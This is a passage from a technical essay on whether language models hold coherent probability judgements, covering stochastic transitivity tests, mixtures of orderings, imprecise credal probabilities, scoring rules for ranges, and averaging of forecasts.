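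Real models violate this assumption. Goldstein himself cites the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can't answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" So incoherent forecasts, such as those Zhu and Griffiths found, may come from incoherent token probabilities and not from the mechanism Goldstein describes.

Coherent probabilities might also exist inside the model, either in the token ratios that Hofweber and colleagues use or in its internal activations. Goldstein denies that these would be beliefs, because the model doesn't combine them with desires to choose what to write. This objection matters for whether models have minds, but a forecaster needs only a number that matches the outcomes, and an internal quantity could match them without being a belief.

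Goldstein concedes that his argument applies only to questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers, and once it has written 30 and 40 per cent for the two bands, only 70 per cent for the whole range is consistent with those answers. He suggests that each conversation might have its own coherent agent even if the underlying model has none.

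However, two conversations can each be coherent and still disagree with each other. If the experimenter first asks about "below 10", the model writes 30 per cent, which fits only view 1, and continues with 40 and 70. If she first asks about "below 15", it writes 30 per cent, which rules out view 1, and it can then give "below 10" no more than 20. A high below 15 degrees therefore has a probability of 70 per cent in the first conversation and 30 per cent in the second. Smolin and Wilder found something similar when they compared answers that followed the same passage of reasoning with answers that followed different ones.

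### Strong stochastic transitivity

Cycles alone can't rule out a single scale, since random error around one also produces cycles. Goldstein mentions in a footnote that language models might choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but he doesn't pursue the idea. To rule out a single scale, an experimenter has to look at how often the language model makes each choice.

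The usual test is strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

For example, if a model picks Oslo over Paris 70 per cent of the time and Paris over Madrid 80 per cent of the time, the condition requires it to pick Oslo over Madrid at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 65 per cent of the time, its majority choices contain no cycle, but it falls 15 points short of the condition.

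Every choice model with one score per event and independent errors from the same distribution, whatever its shape, implies this condition. The chance of choosing A over B then depends only on the gap between their scores. It is one half when the gap is zero, and it never falls as the gap grows. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, both gaps are positive, and the gap between A and C is their sum. A therefore beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

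A model can violate strong stochastic transitivity even when each item has a single score and the errors are independent, if the errors come from different distributions. Suppose Oslo has a score of 7, Paris 6, and a village the model knows little about 5. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the two cities and 4 for the village. The model then picks Oslo over Paris 92 per cent of the time and Paris over the village 60 per cent, but Oslo over the village only 69 per cent. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 92 per cent, so it is 23 points too low. A violation therefore rules out a single scale with equal error, but not a single scale on which the model places some events much more precisely than others.

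### Testing seven models

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies this test to seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

To estimate how large a shortfall chance alone would produce, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their overall win rates, then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it. The real choices fell further short of the condition than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. This was still true when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time, so the violations don't come merely from pooling answers to different prompts.

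The control for labels is less convincing. The researchers gave the items random letters but did not test whether the letters affected the choices. The procedure they describe also keeps the same two letters for each pair of items throughout, so a model that favours "B" over "Q" would favour the same item in that pair every time, which could look like a violation.

To explain the violations, the researchers propose that each model has several orderings. In their mixture model, each answer begins with a random draw of one ordering, which has its own list of Bradley–Terry scores. The model then compares the two items by those scores, or sometimes tosses a coin:

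P(A over B) = sum over orderings of weight × [*α*/2 + (1 − *α*) / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))]

Each ordering has its own scores *s* and its own chance *α* of a coin toss. The fit allows up to five orderings and summarises their weights as an effective number of orderings. Two orderings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4.

### City populations and half-lives

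The two factual tasks are the most similar to judging which event is more likely, because each comparison has a right answer that the model may be unsure of. The table shows the average shortfall beyond what chance would produce, in percentage points, and the effective number of orderings.

| Model | Cities: shortfall | Cities: orderings | Half-lives: shortfall | Half-lives: orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
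| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | 1.1 | – | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

About one ordering is enough to describe the city choices of three of the seven models, and one is enough for the half-life choices of three. For Qwen 3.6, a single scale describes the city choices almost perfectly. Its shortfall of 0.02 points is statistically significant but far too small to matter for ranking.

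A model can stick to one ranking without knowing anything about the items it ranks. The researchers suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives switch between several rankings, while those with none settle on one uninformative ranking.

The two measures don't match well. On half-lives, OLMo has the largest shortfall but needs only one ordering. Both Gemma models have larger shortfalls than DeepSeek, which needs about four. The shortfalls come from single prompts and the orderings from pooled answers, so the measures don't have to agree exactly. Still, if several orderings caused the violations, models with large violations should need more than one ordering.

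DeepSeek's answers in the city task could also come from a single scale on which its score for Denver is very imprecise, like the score for the village in the earlier example. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Two of DeepSeek's orderings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, put it third among the 50 cities, and the most heavily weighted ordering puts it 41st. Sets of three that include Denver violate the condition unusually often, and Louisville causes a similar problem for Qwen 2.5. The researchers call this structured confusion about particular items, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

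The researchers also hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the hidden choices from the rest. The mixture predicted them clearly better than a single Bradley–Terry scale on half-lives and moral dilemmas, but little or no better on cities and jokes. The method is least reliable near its limit of five orderings. In simulations with five true orderings, it recovered the less common ones poorly, so the values of 4.5 and 4.9 are rough. So for cities, there is good evidence against equal random error in most models but only weak evidence for several complete rankings.

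### Cycles in judging, prioritising and moral choice

Cycles are much more common in some tasks and models than in others. They were rare when Zeng and colleagues' models compared passages by relevance, at least when reversals were counted as ties. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models judge which of two chatbots had followed an instruction better. For sets of three chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's choices were intransitive on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choices.

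GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when all three chatbots were about equally good, as expected if it judged them on a single scale with random error. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles hardly changed with the differences in quality, probably because it couldn't detect them and its biases decided most comparisons. Position bias contributed to the cycles but didn't cause all of them. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 chatbots, so a single transitive order was adequate for ranking them overall, but not for every instruction.

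In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a nurse should see first. They show that if the cases have evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores, cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) form only among cases close together in the ranking, so doubling the number of cases should cut the share of cyclic triples to about a quarter. In their data the share stayed roughly constant, which they interpret as a departure from the Bradley–Terry model.

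That conclusion doesn't follow. They made the shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full list, and random subsets contain the same share of cycles on average as the full list, whatever produced the choices, even a perfect Bradley–Terry model.

They also found that Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable from one run to the next on all four datasets, although it had the most cycles, or tied for the most, on three. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four, but its rankings were less repeatable than Qwen's. A model can therefore give nearly the same ranking twice while its choices contain many contradictions, so a repeatable ranking is poor evidence of a single scale behind the choices.

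*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests separately whether a model's choices fit a single order of values and whether they fit a mixture of orders. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, in 12 sets of choices each. By the weaker standard, a set fitted a single order if the choices agreed with that order at least half the time for every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets did. Only 8 sets met the stricter standard of nine times in ten, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of orders.

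A mixture can't explain every pattern of choices. Any order that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so every mixture must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Goldstein's cycle passes this test, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8, which is below the limit of 1. A model that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, fits a single order by the weaker standard but fails this test, because 1 + 1 − 0.5 is 1.5. Some patterns of inconsistent choices therefore cannot come from any set of transitive orders.

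The test is also strict. The researchers read the choice probabilities directly from the models' token probabilities, so there was no sampling error to allow for. A set with values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 would fail by 0.01. They also switched off reasoning, which might have made the choices more consistent. Even so, the result counts against treating a mixture as the default explanation whenever a single order does not fit the choices.

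When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can also create a cycle. In one set, a model might pick A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent and A over C 90 per cent. In another, the figures might be 20, 90 and 0. Each set fits one order, but the averages are 55, 75 and 45 per cent, which put A above B, B above C and C above A. An experimenter who tests only pooled answers could therefore find a single scale or a contradiction that no individual prompt produces.

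### What a mixture does to a reported probability

Suppose a model does switch between three complete views of tomorrow's weather. In one, a rain front crosses Europe. In the other two, the front misses Europe, and a different city might get a shower in each.

| | Weight | Oslo | Paris | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front arrives | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| No front, showers in the north | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
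| No front, showers in the south | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 45% | 44% | 43% |

If the language model draws a new view for each question, it picks Oslo over Paris 70 per cent of the time, Paris over Madrid 70 per cent, and Madrid over Oslo 60 per cent. This is the cycle that the Bradley–Terry model fitted badly earlier. The average probabilities still put the cities in a clear order, with Oslo first, even though the language model usually picks Madrid over Oslo.

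The average for Oslo is 45 per cent, but the model's separate views are 90, 10 and 20 per cent. A user who asks once will see one of those three figures, so a report of 45 per cent does not match any answer the model would give.

The average may still be the best forecast. If fronts arrive on 40 per cent of such days and each kind of shower pattern occurs on 30 per cent, rain will fall in Oslo on 45 per cent of them, provided each view is right about its own days. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of day it will be should say 45 per cent. But the weights could instead reflect accidents of training or wording. The average would then have no connection to the weather, though it might still be more accurate than the separate views. For example, if DeepSeek's rankings of Denver range from 3rd to 41st, their average could easily be closer to the true rank of 19th than either extreme.

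The experimenter can't calculate the 45 per cent from the choices. If the view with the front gave the cities 60, 50 and 40 per cent, the model would make the same choices with the same frequencies, but the average for Oslo would be 33 per cent. She has to collect stated probabilities from many separate conversations to find the average, then compare it with the weather to find out whether the weights mean anything.

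## The view that a range should be reported

An experimenter who doesn't trust the weights behind the 45 per cent average for Oslo can leave them out and report the range across the three views, which is a 10 to 90 per cent chance of rain. Statisticians and philosophers developed a theory of such ranges long before language models existed, because they thought evidence often doesn't justify one exact number.

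### Buying and selling prices

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains in Oslo tomorrow. Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability of rain as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that he assumed anyone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price must be happy to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a detailed theory on Smith's insight in 1991.

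A person's buying and selling prices for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains can differ. Her lower probability of rain is the highest price at which she would buy the ticket, and her upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell it. If she would pay up to 40 cents and would sell for 65 cents or more, her range is 0.40 to 0.65. At 50 cents she would neither buy nor sell.

Refusing both trades is not irrational, since a bookmaker can't exploit her through bets she turns down. Selling the rain ticket for 65 cents has the same result as buying a ticket on dry weather for 35 cents, so the upper probability of rain is 1 minus the lower probability of dry weather. If the bookmaker sells her both tickets at the highest prices she accepts, she pays 75 cents and always collects $1. He could guarantee her a loss only if those two prices added up to more than $1.

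### Sets of probability distributions

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, none of which is singled out as the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. The lower probability of an event is the lowest value any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. The three views of tomorrow's weather form a credal set, with ranges of 10 to 90 per cent for Oslo, 10 to 80 for Paris and 20 to 70 for Madrid.

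A well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg shows what such a set can explain. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single distribution fits both. With a credal set, the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A person who prefers known chances to unknown ones will choose red in the first case and "not red" in the second.

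The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished two situations that both seem to call for a range. Someone may have an exact degree of belief that she can't report exactly, or she may have no exact degree of belief even if she knows her own mind perfectly. Similarly, if Smolin and Wilder are right that a language model has a latent belief, a range is a margin of error around one number, but if there is no such number, better measurement won't find it.

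### Which conflicts a range can absorb

A range can explain why a model refuses a bet that looks favourable at its stated probability. A model that writes 60 per cent for rain but refuses a bet on rain at 2 to 1 may have a range of 30 to 80 per cent. It can write a number from the middle of that range and still refuse the bet because, at 30 per cent, the bet would lose on average.

A credal set can also leave some events unranked. Oslo is more likely than Paris to have rain if the front arrives, but less likely if there are showers in the north, so a set that includes both forecasts doesn't rank the two cities. A model that has to choose might then pick either one, and its choice might change with the order of the options.

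Adding a small bonus to one option can help show whether a model is indifferent or undecided. If it is indifferent between a $10 bet on Oslo and a $10 bet on Paris, adding one cent to the Oslo bet should make it choose Oslo. If it is undecided, the extra cent doesn't settle the choice, because the Paris bet is still clearly better under one of the views. A model with a single scale and a lot of random error would also barely react to one cent, so this test works only if the model's choices are otherwise steady.

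Whether a model's probabilities break the axioms depends on how the experimenter interprets them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90 per cent for rain and 60 per cent for no rain. If these are prices at which it would buy tickets that each pay $1 if the outcome occurs, it would lose for certain, because it would pay $1.50 for both tickets and get back $1. If they are selling prices, they don't guarantee a loss, and they imply a range of 40 to 90 per cent for rain. But if the model was asked for one probability, the experimenter would need some other reason to interpret its answers as upper bounds.

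A strict cycle is still contradictory if each choice means that the chosen option is more likely under every distribution in the set. No distribution can satisfy all the choices in a strict cycle, so the set would be empty.

The cyclic choices are consistent if each one means only "likelier under at least one distribution in the set". Oslo is likelier than Paris and Paris is likelier than Madrid if the front arrives, but Madrid is likelier than Oslo if it doesn't. But on this reading, a set containing every possible distribution fits every possible pattern of choices, so the choices are no longer evidence about the model's probabilities. This reading also doesn't explain well why a model would make the same cyclic choices 99 times in 100, unless the model consistently breaks ties the same way.

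### Asking for bounds or several estimates

The most direct method is to ask for both bounds. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask a model for the smallest probability it considers plausible for each candidate answer and the largest it considers defensible. A program checks that the lower bounds add up to no more than 1, and repeats the request until they do. For a single answer, the width of the range is the upper bound minus the lower. For a full set of mutually exclusive answers, they use 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds, so lower bounds of 0.5 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather give a width of 0.2. Because the program discards incoherent replies, the remaining ones can't be used to measure how coherent the model is.

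Some evidence suggests that the widths reflect missing knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5 mini infer a word-scrambling rule from examples in which some letters were randomly lower-case. More random lower-casing reduced the model's ordinary stated confidence but barely changed the width of its ranges. When the model saw more examples, its error rate fell and its ranges narrowed, but its ordinary confidence did not rise to match.

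The same researchers also have a betting prompt, which asks for the most the model would pay for a ticket on each answer that pays $1 if the answer is correct, and requires the prices to add up to exactly $1. If the model would pay 60 cents for rain and 40 cents for dry weather, its selling price for rain is also 60 cents ($1 minus 40 cents), so the requirement rules out a range. To get a range from this prompt, an experimenter has to let the prices add up to less than $1.

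Another approach is to ask for several estimates in one answer. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared a single stated probability with five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model considered it. The weights had to add up to 1. Each of the 15 model set-ups read captions of photographs and judged how likely it was that a statement about the scene was true. In separate conversations, each set-up judged the same statement with an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely.

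Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5 per cent or below, or 95 per cent or above) in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But the weighted average tended to respond less to new information. With a single estimate, the extra sentence moved the probability in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average, depending on the set-up. With five, the movement ranged from 13.7 points smaller to 0.5 points larger than with one.

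The spread of the five estimates depended on how Jhang presented the new sentence. For the open model Gemma 31B, the spread shrank by 13 per cent when Jhang stated the sentence as fact and grew by 8 per cent when the sentence began with "Someone said that". A sensible measure of doubt might behave this way. The dataset gives only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so the experiment can't show whether the averages or the spreads were accurate.

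Five weighted estimates are not yet a range in Walley's sense. Suppose a model estimates the probability of rain as 50, 60, 70, 75 and 80 per cent, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Anyone who accepts the weights has a single probability, the weighted average of 68 per cent. To get a range, the experimenter has to drop the weights and report 50 to 80 per cent. The estimates are also not independent, because the model writes them one after another in the same answer.

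### Using samples, bets and model variants

The experimenter can instead ask for the same probability in several separate conversations, with identical or varied wording, and take the lowest and highest answers. Yang and colleagues do this with five runs of one model, and also with one answer from each of three models. The drawback is that the range grows with the number of answers. If the answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between the lowest and highest averages 23 points for five answers and 39 for 25. Reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles avoids this, because they approach fixed values as the number of answers increases.

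Bets can produce two kinds of range. Bets on one outcome give a bracket, such as 20 to 33 per cent, whose width depends on which bets the experimenter offered. Finding lower and upper probabilities requires bets on both outcomes. The model in the earlier example starts accepting bets at a gain of 3 points for rain and 1.33 for dry weather. These gains correspond to paying 25 cents and 43 cents for $1 tickets, so its lower probability of rain is 25 per cent and its upper probability is 57 per cent (100 minus 43).

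The same choices also fit the earlier explanation, that the model gives rain a probability of exactly 40 per cent and counts losses double. Offering the same prize in both options can distinguish the two explanations. A model that gives rain exactly 40 per cent should choose a bet that wins the prize if it rains over a known 30 per cent chance of the prize, and a bet that wins if it stays dry over a known 50 per cent chance. A model that judges each bet by its lower probability should take the known chance both times.

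*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) builds a credal set from five variants of one open model. Each variant has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The adapters are trained on the same dataset, but with different settings and different random resamples of the data. Each variant gives every candidate answer a token probability, and the lowest and highest of the five become the answer's bounds.

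Under interval dominance, the system eliminates an answer if its upper bound is below another answer's lower bound, and returns all the answers that remain. It therefore gives a single answer only if that answer's lower bound is above the upper bound of every alternative. The rule is cautious because it uses only the bounds.

| | Oslo | Paris | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
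| Variant 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Range | 0.40–0.50 | 0.30–0.45 | 0.05–0.30 |

Interval dominance eliminates Madrid but keeps Paris, because Paris's upper bound of 0.45 is above Oslo's lower bound of 0.40. But both variants give Oslo a higher probability than Paris. Two ranges can therefore overlap even when every distribution in the set ranks the events the same way. Maximality, a rule that uses the full distributions, would eliminate Paris as well.

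On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer to 87–92 per cent of questions when it had the relevant background information and 65–71 per cent when it had the wrong information, depending on the base model. Disagreement among the variants is therefore some indication that evidence is missing. However, all five variants share a base model, so they can agree on its mistakes. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have.

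A ten-point range from one method isn't comparable with a ten-point range from another, because the methods measure different things.

| Method | What the width measures | What a width of zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for both bounds | The doubt the model reports about its number | The model wrote the same number twice |
| Several estimates in one answer | Variation among numbers written together | The model repeated one estimate |
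| Separate samples or prompts | Instability of the answers | The model always gives the same answer, right or wrong |
| Bracket from bets on one outcome | Gaps between the bets offered | The experimenter found the exact switching point |
| Bets on both outcomes | Reluctance to bet either way | The buying and selling prices are equal |
| Model variants | Sensitivity to the choices made in training | The variants agree, perhaps on a shared mistake |

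The range a model reports can differ from the spread of its answers across samples. A model that writes "70" in every conversation has no spread, but it might give bounds of 40 and 90 when asked for them. Another model's answers might vary between 50 and 90, yet it might report bounds of 68 and 72.

### Why ranges are hard to score

One wet or dry day can't show that a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the probability of rain was wrong. But if a model gives this range on 100 days, an evaluator can check whether rain fell on roughly 60 to 80 of them. A model that always answers "0 to 1" passes this test whatever the weather, so a useful score has to favour narrower ranges without encouraging false precision.

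In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove that no score for ranges is strictly proper in the ordinary setting. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well on average as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set, and strictly proper if the honest report also does better under at least one of them. They also show that a proper score must give every report the same result.

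Let D(*p*) be the average score for reporting "0 to 1" minus the average for reporting exactly 0.7, when the true probability of rain is *p*. D is linear in *p* because *p* only sets how often each outcome occurs.

- A forecaster with no idea about the weather must not lose by honestly reporting "0 to 1", so D(*p*) can't be negative for any *p*.
- A forecaster who believes exactly 0.7 must not lose by reporting 0.7, so D(0.7) can't be positive.

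D(0.7) is therefore 0. A straight line that is zero at 0.7 and is never negative on either side must be zero everywhere, so the two reports always get the same score. The same argument works for any other range compared with "0 to 1".

In the remedy Singh and colleagues offer, the person who will use the forecast tells the forecaster in advance how she will turn a range into a decision, and the forecaster receives a share of the resulting gain or loss. If the user always acts on the midpoint, the forecaster has no reason to report anything but the midpoint. So she announces that she will choose the weights for the two ends of the range at random, after she has seen the report.

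Suppose the user picks a point in the reported range uniformly at random and scores it with the Brier score. A forecaster whose range is 0.6 to 0.8 can't say which report will score best, because that depends on which probability in her range she uses. The remedy assumes that she chooses this probability using the user's weights. If the user picks the point a quarter of the way up, the forecaster assigns rain a probability of 0.65 and wants her report to give 0.65 at that point too. Her report matches her probability at every point only if she reports 0.6 to 0.8. If she reports 0.7 instead, she expects her Brier score to be worse by 0.0033 on average, so the incentive to report her range honestly is small.

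The incentive also disappears if the forecaster cares only about her score against real outcomes. Averaged over the random picks, the score for a range is

Brier score of the midpoint + width² / 12

The range from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore scores 0.0033 worse than a plain 0.7, whatever the outcome. The range from 0 to 1 scores 0.333, compared with 0.25 for a plain 0.5. A model trained on these scores alone would do best by shrinking every range to a point. This fits an earlier impossibility result, cited by Singh and colleagues, which says that scores for ranges must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts beat some imprecise ones.

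### Ranges that grow or never shrink

Critics of ranges object that learning something can make a range wider, an effect known as dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and you have no idea whether it is raining in Oslo, so your range for rain is 0 to 1. A friend who has seen both tells you either "heads and rain, or tails and dry" or "heads and dry, or tails and rain". If the probability of rain is *r* and the toss is independent of the weather, the first message changes the probability of heads from one half to

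0.5*r* / (0.5*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)) = *r*

The second message changes it to 1 − *r*. Since *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, either message widens your estimate for heads from exactly 0.5 to the full range from 0 to 1. It seems odd that you can predict this loss of precision before your friend speaks.

Defenders can reply that the first message linked the coin to something you know nothing about. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if it is raining, so you should be exactly as unsure of one as of the other. The new range looks like a loss of information because it leaves out this connection, which the full credal set keeps. Bradley also defends credal sets against this objection in a thesis on scientific uncertainty.

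A related worry is that a very wide range may never narrow. Suppose each distribution in the set starts with two imagined days of Oslo weather, split in any proportion between wet and dry. The range for the probability of rain is then 0 to 1. After ten real days, seven of them wet, the range is 7/12 to 9/12, or 58 to 75 per cent. But if the set also includes distributions that start with a million imagined dry days or a million wet ones, ten real days leave the range close to 0 to 1. Whoever builds the set therefore has to use judgement to limit how much imagined data each distribution starts with.

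These objections concern ranges that come from updating a credal set. A language model that writes bounds may instead write new ones when it reads new evidence. In the word-scrambling experiment, the model's ranges narrowed as it saw more examples, but nothing guarantees that its new bounds follow from the old ones.

### Deciding with a range

The other main objection is that ranges leave people undecided. Someone whose range for rain is 0.40 to 0.65 can't tell whether to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, yet she must decide. Defenders of ranges reply that she really is undecided, and that a single number would hide this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Mark Kaplan argued that a person who adopts exact probabilities on weak evidence is not responding properly to that evidence.

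She can still act by adding a decision rule. Under the cautious rule, maximin, she chooses the option with the best worst case. She leaves the ticket, because at 0.40 it loses 10 cents on average. Under the optimistic rule, maximax, she compares the best cases instead and buys it. When Yang and colleagues compared several rules on trivia questions, some of them ambiguous, maximin best matched the answers the models chose. This makes maximin a reasonable description of how those models choose, but doesn't show that it is a good rule for the user.

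The cautious rule can also account for the severity of mistakes. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *κ* points, the version that Manchingal and colleagues describe answers only when the lower probability is at least *κ*/(1 + *κ*). With *κ* = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so a system with a range of 0.70 to 0.90 would decline to answer, while one that used the midpoint of 0.80 would answer. If such answers are right 80 per cent of the time, declining gives up an average gain of 0.2 points per question, but if they are right only 70 per cent of the time, it avoids an average loss of 0.2 points.

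## Does averaging many answers remove the inconsistency?

If a model's conflicting answers are noisy readings of one underlying belief, averaging enough of them should recover that belief. If the answers share a mistake, or no single belief underlies them, the average will be more stable than a single answer but may be no closer to the truth. How much averaging helps therefore depends on how much of the error varies between answers.

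### What averaging guarantees

Suppose a model gives rain in Oslo a probability of 0.6 and then, to the same question, 0.8. It rains. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the mean forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts, since each is 0.1 away from their mean. For any set of forecasts *p* with mean *m*, and an outcome *o*,

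average of (*p* − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + average of (*p* − *m*)²

This identity follows from writing *p* − *o* as (*p* − *m*) + (*m* − *o*), squaring it, and averaging over the answers. The cross term, 2(*p* − *m*)(*m* − *o*), averages to zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) trace the identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

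The mean forecast's Brier score is therefore never worse than the average of the separate forecasts' scores. It can be worse than the best forecast's score, as in this example, where the forecast of 0.8 scored 0.04.

The gain is the same whatever the outcome. If Oslo stays dry, the two errors average 0.50 and the mean forecast's error is 0.49. Averaging would help even a model that wrote random numbers between 0 and 1, reducing its error from 0.333 for single answers to about 0.25 for the average of many. A better Brier score after averaging is therefore not evidence that the model has a latent belief.

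Averaging leaves any shared bias in place. Suppose rain falls on half of all days like tomorrow, and the model's answers vary independently around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected Brier score for the mean of *n* answers is

0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01/*n*

The 0.25 comes from chance, which no forecaster could avoid, and the 0.04 comes from the bias of 0.2 that all the answers share. Averaging shrinks only the last term. Averaging two answers gives half of the possible gain, five gives 80 per cent and ten gives 90 per cent. The average of a thousand answers would still score 0.29.

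### Repeating, rewording and changing the model

An experimenter can average answers over repeats of one prompt, over different wordings or over different models, and each kind of averaging removes a different part of the error. Suppose the evidence supports a 50 per cent chance of rain, but a model answers 74 per cent. Suppose also that 10 of the 24 excess points come from a bias that all models share, 6 from a bias specific to this model, 5 from the wording and 3 from random sampling.

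| What the experimenter averages over | Errors that remain | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one answer) | All four | 74% |
| Repeats of one prompt | Shared habit, model, wording | 71% |
| Many wordings, one model | Shared habit, model | 66% |
| Many wordings and models | Shared habit | 60% |

Averaging relies on the errors of different wordings and models cancelling out. If every wording mentions yesterday's storm, the answers may all be too high, and their average would be too high as well.

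In an early study, Zhu and Griffiths asked four models, including GPT-4, the same questions five times. The answers varied most when their mean was near 50 per cent. They also combined answers about 24 pairs of related events into sums that should be zero if the answers are consistent. The average across the pairs was not close to zero, which it should have been if random variation were the only problem.

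Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave like people in a theory called the Bayesian Sampler. According to this theory, someone judging an event with an underlying probability *θ* imagines *N* cases and combines them with a prior centred on 50 per cent, whose strength is *β*. Her average answer is

(*Nθ* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*)

Suppose *N* is 10 and *β* is 1, and the underlying probabilities are 0.2 for a high below 10 degrees, 0.2 for a high from 10 to 15, and 0.4 for any high below 15. These are coherent, but the average answers are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.42, so the two parts add up to 0.50 instead of 0.42. Asking more times gives a more precise estimate of these averages but doesn't make them coherent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were less incoherent, so the size of the bias may be different in current models.

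In a newer test, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025, *AIA Forecaster*) ran a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater ten times on each of 498 ForecastBench questions, with each run searching for its own news. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of ten had 0.1140. Averaging ten runs achieves about 90 per cent of the possible gain, so averaging an unlimited number would have scored about 0.1135. Random differences between runs therefore account for only about 4 per cent of the single-forecast score. The gain still matters, because averaging ten runs closed more than half of the gap between a single forecast and the superforecasters' median, which scored 0.1110 on the same questions.

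The researchers also tested different numbers of runs on a larger set of 1,610 questions, made from 322 prediction markets at five dates each. The score improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly from five to 15, as expected from the 1/*n* term.

There is much less evidence about averaging across wordings. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes ForecastBench's own combined forecasts, which use three models with three prompts each. Pooling all nine doesn't show whether any gain comes from the prompts or the models.

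### Mean, median or odds

The experimenter also has to choose how to average. Suppose five answers about rain are 55, 60, 70, 75 and 98 per cent.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 71.6% |
| Median | 70% |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest) | 68.3% |
| Mean of the log-odds, converted back | 78.4% |

The median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of the 98 per cent answer. Averaging log-odds increases it, because log-odds change quickly near 0 and 100 per cent. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities and that of the "no" probabilities, then rescaling the two means to add up to 1.

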